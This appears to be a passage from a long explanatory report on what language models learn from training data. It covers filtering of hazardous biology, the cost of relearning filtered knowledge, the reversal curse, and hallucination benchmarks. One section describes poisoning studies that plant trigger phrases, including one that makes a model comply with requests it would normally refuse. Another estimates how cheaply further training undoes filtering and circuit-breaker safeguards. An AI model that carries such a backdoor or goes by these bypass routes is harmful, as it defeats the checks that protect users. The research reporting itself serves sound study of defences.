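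Developers might correct this in post-training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token filtering makes the task easier because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. If so, filtered models should have trouble telling one medical field from another, and the researchers found that they did. A developer could teach such a model to refuse questions on the whole subject, but probably not to refuse questions on only part of it.

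### Reading what the model never learned

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A language model wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

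It is less clear how much this open-book result adds to the risk. As *Deep Ignorance* points out, a person who can find the right abstract can read it without a model's help. Besides copying an answer from a paragraph, hazardous work would require somebody to know what to look for and notice when a source is wrong. Human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), nobody had directly tested this in large models. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore be nearly as capable as an unfiltered one, or considerably less capable.

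One post-training method, circuit breaking, did help. It trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity, and models with this safeguard tended to fail the questions even when the prompt included the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood further training on the subject followed by open-book questions.

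The open-book result can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods, in addition to filtering its training data. They had a language model rewrite the 24,453 biology documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was radically changed and filled with school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final stage of training. The false documents may have slowed later relearning slightly, but the researchers found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Further training on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores.

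False text shouldn't teach correct facts, so the rise probably has more to do with the test than with what the models learned. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models use shortcuts in the questions. They had also rewritten each document separately, so the collection probably didn't repeat any one false claim often enough for the models to adopt it. An earlier Anthropic experiment did implant false beliefs, which suggests that the failure was partly due to execution.

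### What it costs to restore the knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* tested how durable filtering is by further training the finished models on the documents that had supplied the blocklist. The filtered models regained some of the hazardous knowledge, but slowly. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models that relied on post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while circuit breaking had mostly hidden it.

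Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, has a similar weakness. Casper and colleagues report that when outside testers attack such methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps, even where their developers had claimed far more. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, an unlearned model started out much worse at medical text than the filtered ones, but improved steeply as soon as further training began, as if most of the knowledge were still there. With 1.8 billion weights, the unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model than a model trained with medical tokens removed, but only 1.5 times fewer than one trained with medical documents removed. This advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies used different subjects, models and measures of recovery.

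Even 10,000 steps is not much work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard on the 6.9-billion-weight model would cost less than $100. A rough calculation agrees. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 305 million tokens need

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

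This takes about 11 hours at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100, a common AI chip. They price an hour at $4, so the total is about $43. Even if full recovery took several times as many steps, the computation would cost only a few hundred dollars.

This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. *Deep Ignorance* notes that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and argues that good data may be the real obstacle. Hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. But nobody has measured how good the text has to be, so the obstacle could be serious or slight.

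Maiwald and colleagues also measured recovery directly, in models of 8 million to 3 billion weights trained on protein sequences instead of text, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and had little effect on others, and the gap widened as the models grew. Further training on the missing sequences closed it. The most expensive case, at 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. At 650 million weights, recovery made the model slightly worse on other proteins, but by less than a tenth of what it regained on viral ones. In one of the largest models, a single virus family accounted for about 77% of the performance lost to filtering, so an average score could hide subjects that the filter barely affected.

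The two studies of model size found opposite trends in recovery. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining data to recover in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a larger share in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. One possible reason is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how much data a model hundreds of times larger would need to recover.

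Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Different sets of weights can produce identical answers but respond differently to further training, so how quickly a model relearns a subject depends on its particular weights as well as on what it knows. They prove that the absence of information alone can't guarantee slow relearning. In tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models, switching to an equivalent set of weights could erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage.

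The proof is convincing about guarantees. The experiment is less decisive, because it had only three runs of 293 updates each, and the filtered model still scored somewhat lower on questions it hadn't trained on. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once the representation is taken into account, which seems too strong for such a short test. The result does mean that "resists 10,000 steps" describes particular attacks on particular weights, and that a better attack could need far fewer steps. It doesn't affect the earlier finding that the filtered model lacks the knowledge at release.

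Filtering might last longer if developers also trained against the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus. They then used some of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make this text less probable. Afterwards they counted how much medical text each model had to read before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about a billion weights were:

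| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Increase in prediction error on biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the medical text needed to catch up by about 20, and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than unlearning or token filtering. Its advantage over document filtering alone also grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model. The amount needed is still small, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text and an H100 could process them in under a minute at the speed assumed above. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the medical training well past the catch-up point, the suppressed model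 matched the token-filtered one on medical questions. These token counts are not comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured recovery by test scores in a larger model. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same subject in models of the same size.

### Filtering at the scale of commercial models

Developers of leading models say little about their filtering. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* listed several that had publicly mentioned removing harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models.

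Reflection AI is a recent exception in describing what it removed. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the corpus for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. The report says future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which implies that Beam's did not. It therefore gives no reason to think that weapons-relevant technical text was missing from the training data. Reflection AI relies instead on post-training, after which Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests. The company also judged that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open models. Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model,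 withheld large groups of viral sequences from training.

Beam's corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens is 43 times as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. If the same proportion of a corpus that size were hazardous and a filter missed the same fraction of it, 43 times as much hazardous text would get through. Larger models may also learn more from each document the filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need stricter filtering. Yet the experiments on medicine and proteins found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier could still work well at sufficient scale if they set it to remove more text. These results are encouraging, but the largest model in either experiment had 3 billion weights.

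The subject of the removed documents probably matters as much as scale. Studies that filtered out toxic language sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. Technical facts appear in far fewer documents, so removing those documents has more effect. Even for technical subjects, results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering out narrow scientific topics did not produce a durable safeguard, and a report that one filter was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering may be harder still for computer security, because defenders and attackers learn from largely the same material.

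None of these experiments compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a model anywhere near Beam's size, and none measured real hazardous work. They used harmless questions and stand-in subjects instead. The *Deep Ignorance* models handled only text and were not trained as assistants. A commercial model goes through extensive post-training, which could reintroduce a subject that the pretraining filter removed, and the model may be able to infer some missing facts from hints the filter left behind. A developer that wanted to rely on filtering would have to test the finished model with its search tools connected and, if the weights are open, test it again after further training on the missing subject.

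## Training experiments that scatter, repeat or falsify facts

Researchers can't reliably use an ordinary web corpus to test whether a model can infer a fact from the hints that a filter leaves behind, because the filter may have missed some direct statements of that fact. Instead, they invent a fact or disguise a real one, so that they control everything the model reads about it. This also lets them vary how often the fact appears, how the documents word it, and whether it is true.

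### Scattered hints

The disguised cities in *Connecting the Dots* were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training text gave their distances from known cities at least 2,000 km away, with random errors of up to 200 km. The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different code names for the cities. The models gave a city's real name correctly 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a city's local dish from five options, with the wrong ones from nearby countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

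Four other tasks hid different kinds of information:

| Task | What the model read | What it had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Distances and directions | The city's real name | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but the probabilities leaned the right way in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The formula | Right for most simple formulas, poor on more complex ones |
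| Mixed functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two of five they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value (guessing gives 50%) |

The coin task shows most clearly that the models combined information from many documents. Each document reported one flip, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time.

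The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the hints in the prompt, without letting GPT-3.5 write out any reasoning. It did worse than the trained models on every task, and no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parity. The trained models therefore probably made the inference during training instead of recalling the hints when they saw the question. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the trained models had thousands of examples.

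*Connecting the Dots* calls the ability unreliable because results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. This is only weak evidence that size matters, because the models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI's service trains them.

Using famous cities also helped. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the training text included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Its pretraining outweighed this evidence, which suggests it would struggle to infer anything obscure.

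Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation that fits this. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and found that training had mostly taught it to add nearly the same set of numbers to its internal activity, whatever the text. The model could also answer questions about the hidden city or function when they trained a single such set from scratch and added it wherever the code name appeared. They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions on topics such as food and language, and that training pushes the code name towards that representation.

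If so, these experiments show a model connecting a new label to something it had already learned. Working out a technical value that no document states could be much harder. The effect also depended on the training method. It almost disappeared on both tasks when Wang and colleagues trained small add-on weights in every layer of Gemma, but returned when they trained a single well-chosen layer.

### Joining two separate facts

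To work out the valve setting of the fictional Tarnbeck P7, a model needs a different kind of inference: it must join facts from two separate documents. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested this with invented people in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 wordings, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included this combined question with its answer, so that the models could learn to join the two facts. The test used the other 243 couples.

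All four models could recall the separate facts, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance on questions that combined them. They succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one was a real fact from pretraining. For instance, a model that had learned only that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

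This suggests that a model is unlikely to make the P7 inference in a single step, since both premises are obscure and come from separate documents. But the models generally did well once they could write out the steps, and many current assistants do that by default. A developer who tests a filter only on answers given without written steps could therefore miss facts that the finished assistant can work out.

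Ordinary pretraining may not teach models to combine facts well either. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* reports that none of 64 models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights and trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, learned even two-step reasoning. Larger models do seem to answer more two-step questions about real people and places, but a web page may state the combined answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined the facts itself.

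Other follow-ups mostly concern behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that a model trained on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure. A model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in that century.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then put sample conversations in the prompt to see if it could name the bot. It could name the bot that always answers in German, but for one that uses words beginning with vowels, the samples made the right name less likely.

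Pretraining experiments on grammar provide better evidence. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) filtered out the sentences that showed the pattern directly, then identified the 60,000 remaining sentences that most influenced how well a model handled it. Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group, for every pattern and all five reference models. So scattered evidence does affect what a model learns in pretraining, at least for grammar, where every page of text contains some.

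Nobody appears to have shown the same for realistic technical knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* concluded in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. Models have improved a great deal since, so this conclusion needs retesting.

### Repetition and wording

A fact that the corpus states outright can still be hard to recall. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on all the biographies, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

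| What the model read about each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, same order | 41% |
| Five biographies in different words and orders | 96.6% |

Repetition alone did not help. The main model had trained on the biographies 540 times and could continue them almost perfectly, yet it failed most questions. A model more than five times as large did no better after 1,350 passes. The one partial exception was the birth date, which always came first after the person's name. The fixed-order model got it right 33% of the time.

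To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used a simple classifier to identify facts from the models' internal activity. In the fixed-order model, the classifier could almost never identify the employer until the words just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the earlier sentences, such as those giving the birth date and university, instead of to the person. A question that gives only the person's name includes none of those details. In the model trained on five varied biographies of each person, the classifier could identify nearly all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

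Suppose the P7 manual gives the valve setting at the end of a fixed sequence of steps. A model could recite the whole sequence and still fail when a mechanic asks for the setting on its own.

The 9.7% figure is not a good estimate for commercial models. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. Including several differently worded biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one. A web corpus contains many question-and-answer pages and many differently worded accounts of famous people, so a commercial model may well recall a fact that appeared in only one wording.

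Both parts of *Physics of Language Models* recommend training on text that another model has rewritten in several ways. This should make rare facts easier to recall, but also any hazardous or private facts that the filter missed. Removing duplicates afterwards might not help, since rewritten copies don't match word for word.

### Facts that work in one direction

Training a model on many wordings of a fact may not teach it to recall the fact in reverse if every wording keeps the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the description always first in one group of facts and the name always first in the other. When given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time for the first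 group and never for the second, where it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

Models fail to reverse facts learned in training because they are trained to predict each word from the words before it. Training on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" teaches a model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can easily name the composer from the title, so it can interpret the relation correctly.

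Real facts show a similar gap. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given those parents' names, could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts appear rarely. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

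Other remedies work to some extent. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on facts stated in both orders made accuracy nearly the same in the two directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a one-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. This counts against the view that autoregressive models can never answer such questions.

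It is less clear what models learn from such remedies. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied methods that train a model to fill in missing words and found signs that it stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries. If so, the model has learned two facts rather than one that it can use both ways.

Privacy tests should check both directions, from name to number and from number to name. A model that can't give Jane Smith's telephone number might still be able to name her when given the number, if the source listed the number first.

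### Stored but hard to reach

The best evidence on whether these results hold for recent models comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model also answered four new questions about it correctly more often than not, two in the original direction and two reversed.

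GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Rare facts were the main problem. The leading models had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones, within a few percentage points, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 points lower. Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones, although the models recognized the right answer equally well in either direction when choosing from a list.

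Large commercial models still store some facts that they can't recall directly. They also still have trouble with reversed questions, though less than GPT-3, which failed on nearly all of them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, with the largest gains on rare facts and reversed questions.

Calderon and colleagues set a strict standard, counting a fact as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Their storage figures come from Wikipedia, which developers favour as training text and which other sites copy and paraphrase, so they don't show that GPT-5 has stored 95% of what appears in obscure pump manuals. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

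### Planting a trigger and planting a falsehood

Anyone who can publish on the web can potentially add to a model's training data, and some may do so to change the model's behaviour, which researchers call poisoning. Two forms of poisoning need separate evidence. One plants a trigger, a phrase that sets off unwanted behaviour in a model that otherwise works normally. The other is meant to change a model's belief, meaning the answer it gives to an ordinary question.

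Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on corpora that grew in proportion to the model. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model chooses between at each step, which is higher for gibberish than for coherent text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

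With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so together they made up

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell more than 20-fold, but the effect stayed about the same. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the dilution.

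The same pattern appeared with a trigger that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, and with one planted during fine-tuning to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language trigger. How fast it faded depended on how the planted documents were mixed in, but three test cases were too few to find a rule.

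The figure of 250 does not apply to false beliefs. A trigger phrase probably appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. But when a document makes a false claim about a common medicine, thousands of other pages state the truth. In *Deep Ignorance*, deliberately false biology documents failed as a safeguard, which also suggests that false text doesn't reliably produce a consistent false answer.

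In a 2025 study of medical misinformation, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with false medical text. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, although they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the size that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, this share would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much text as their 250 planted documents. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different effects, and Alber and colleagues did not test whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

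Obscure facts may be the easiest to falsify. If a forum post gives the P7's setting as 4 bar and the real manual is the only page that contradicts it, little in the training data favors the manual's figure. An honest typing error would have the same effect as a deliberate falsehood. Anyone who knows the right setting could find the error by asking the model about the P7. A trigger phrase is harder to find, because an ordinary test would almost never include it.

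### What invented facts can settle

The Tom Cruise example could have several explanations. Web pages may mention the son before the mother, or OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues found the same gap in base models without such training, but they couldn't inspect those models' training data. In the experiment with invented composers, the researchers randomly assigned the facts to one order or the other. Order was the only difference between the groups, so it caused the failure. The experiments with biographies and planted documents similarly show that wording and dose have causal effects.

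Invented facts also have drawbacks. Most of these experiments added them in a short burst of further training, and Balesni and colleagues found that models could use real facts from pretraining in ways that they couldn't use two newly learned ones, so a failure with invented facts may underestimate what a model can do with real ones. The biography experiments came much closer to pretraining, but their models had fewer than a billion weights and were trained almost entirely on the biographies, repeated hundreds of times. A commercial model's training data might include the P7 manual once among trillions of other tokens, and none of these experiments shows how many mentions or different wordings such a model would need.

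No one has yet run the experiment that would help most with data filtering. Researchers could choose a real but harmless technical fact, remove every statement of it from a large corpus, and train two models, one on the corpus with the remaining hints left in and one with them removed. If only the first model could answer questions about the fact, with or without written reasoning, the hints would be the cause.

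## Question benchmarks: where released models are right and wrong

Experiments with invented facts show how repetition and wording affect learning. To measure how often a released assistant is right about real facts, such as a point of contract law or a musician's birthday, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some benchmarks now count wrong answers separately from abstentions. By that count, two of the leading models of late 2026 differ far more in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining than in how often they answer correctly.

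### Accuracy follows the number of mentions

An early study of uneven accuracy, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), compared models' answers with the contents of their training data. The researchers used entity linking, in which software identifies the people, places and things mentioned in a text, to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and the correct answer. For "Which company makes the P7 pump?", they would have counted documents that mention both the P7 and Tarnbeck, its fictional maker. The count is rough because a document can mention both without stating that Tarnbeck makes the P7.

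Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training corpus. This held across several question sets, corpora and model sizes, including a model with 176 billion weights. The researchers also report a causal relationship. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because well-known subjects may also attract easier questions. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on facts with little support in the corpus. Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy also rises with the popularity of the subject.

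Newer models still show this pattern, though the reason may have changed. Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 had stored most rare Wikipedia facts but recalled them less reliably than popular ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test in which Wikipedia supports every answer, so a model that gets one wrong had probably seen the fact in training. The test's developers kept only questions that were hard for models, so scores on it are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

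Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, give some indirect evidence that even obscure facts tend to reach a model by more than one path. They cut OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 better ones. At one stage they dropped 809 questions because a listed source belonged to a publisher that restricts AI companies' use of its pages. If those pages had been the models' only source, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have done badly on the dropped questions, and removing them should have raised its score sharply. Its score rose from 54.4 to 55.0. Other sites may have carried the same facts, or developers may have collected the pages before the restrictions began. Either way, a publisher who restricts AI crawlers can't assume that models will not learn what is on its site.

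### Knowing more and being right more often

Suppose that model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Model B answers 65, gets 55 right, and replies "I don't know" to the other 35. A knows more, but B's answers are right 85% of the time and A's only 60%. Benchmarks score this in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 55% |
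| Precision | Right answers ÷ questions answered | 60% | 85% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of accuracy and precision | 60 | 67 |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 100% | 22% |
| Net score | Right answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | 20 | 45 |

A ranks above B only on accuracy. It gives 5 more right answers than B, but also 30 more wrong ones. A is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true in a pub quiz, but probably not when the questions are about a relief valve.

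SimpleQA Verified uses the F1 score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6, when the benchmark launched in September 2025. The net score and hallucination rate come from *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics. The models had no search tool and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Even so, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have come fourth.

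Models have improved quickly since then. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the highest net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. By spring 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33, and in September GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected others, so the old and new scores aren't comparable. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

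These net scores hide very different habits, which a little arithmetic can recover. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so with a net score of 46 it must have answered 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, and the only combination that also gives a net score of 54 is about 59% right and 5% wrong. The same method works for older models (figures rounded):

| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
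|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original test | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high), original test | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), original test | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 behaves like model A and Gemini 4 Carbon like model B. Fable answered about 9% more of the questions correctly, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers. A reader who can't check the answers should probably choose Carbon, even though its accuracy is lower.

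A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. On the September leaderboard, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but was nowhere near the top on accuracy. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. It can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly, or its net score would have put it in the top three. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but that description fits Argon better.

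The order at the top may already have changed, since ARC Prize's *Results* page lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, with test dates in November 2026. The percentages depend heavily on how the developers chose their questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and discarded those that were too easy for leading models. An assistant that gets 22% of these wrong will make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, such as what the capital of France is.

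### Fields and languages

A model's overall rank is a poor guide to its performance in a particular field. When Jackson and colleagues divided their questions into six fields, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, while Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall. All of these models are about a year old, so the ranking doesn't help anyone choose a model today, but there is little reason to think newer models are strong in every field.

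Someone choosing a model for tax law or cardiology would want results for an even narrower topic, but those results are much less precise. If the 3,000 questions in the new version are spread evenly over 42 topics, each topic has about 71. A model that gets 60% of 71 questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 71%. Most differences between two models on one topic would fall within that margin of error.

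Other tests cover a different mix of subjects. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, 18% of that benchmark's questions are about politics, 15% about art, 12% about sports and 10% about music. A high score is mostly evidence of general knowledge, so a law firm or hospital could learn little from it.

There is less evidence on how accuracy varies by language. Every question in the original AA-Omniscience test was in English, and many of the sources came from the United States and Britain. Artificial Analysis tests other languages with Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of about 400 four-option questions in each of 16 languages, including Spanish, Yoruba and Burmese. With 400 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small gaps between languages may be due to chance. A multiple-choice test also can't measure how often a model would invent an answer in Burmese instead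 of declining to answer.

Models probably make more factual errors in languages with less text on the web. A fact that thousands of English pages repeat may appear on only a few in Burmese. The small Gemma model that put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic shows that an error can depend on the language of the prompt. A reliability score measured in English may therefore not apply to the same questions in another language.

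### What reasoning adds

Written reasoning can help models with factual questions as well as mathematics. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, it helped models recall facts they couldn't state directly, perhaps because writing down related facts provides more cues.

More reasoning seems to improve scores very little once a model already reasons at length, since it cannot supply facts that are missing from the weights. Artificial Analysis tests some models at several levels of effort. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy on the new version of the test was 68% at its maximum setting and 67% one step lower, and GPT-5.5's on the original test was 57% and 56%. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh", which allows more reasoning.

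Reasoning may even increase the number of false statements, because it tends to make answers longer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated as much as its ordinary chat model. Models that reasoned more gave more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and an answer with fifteen claims has a 54% chance.

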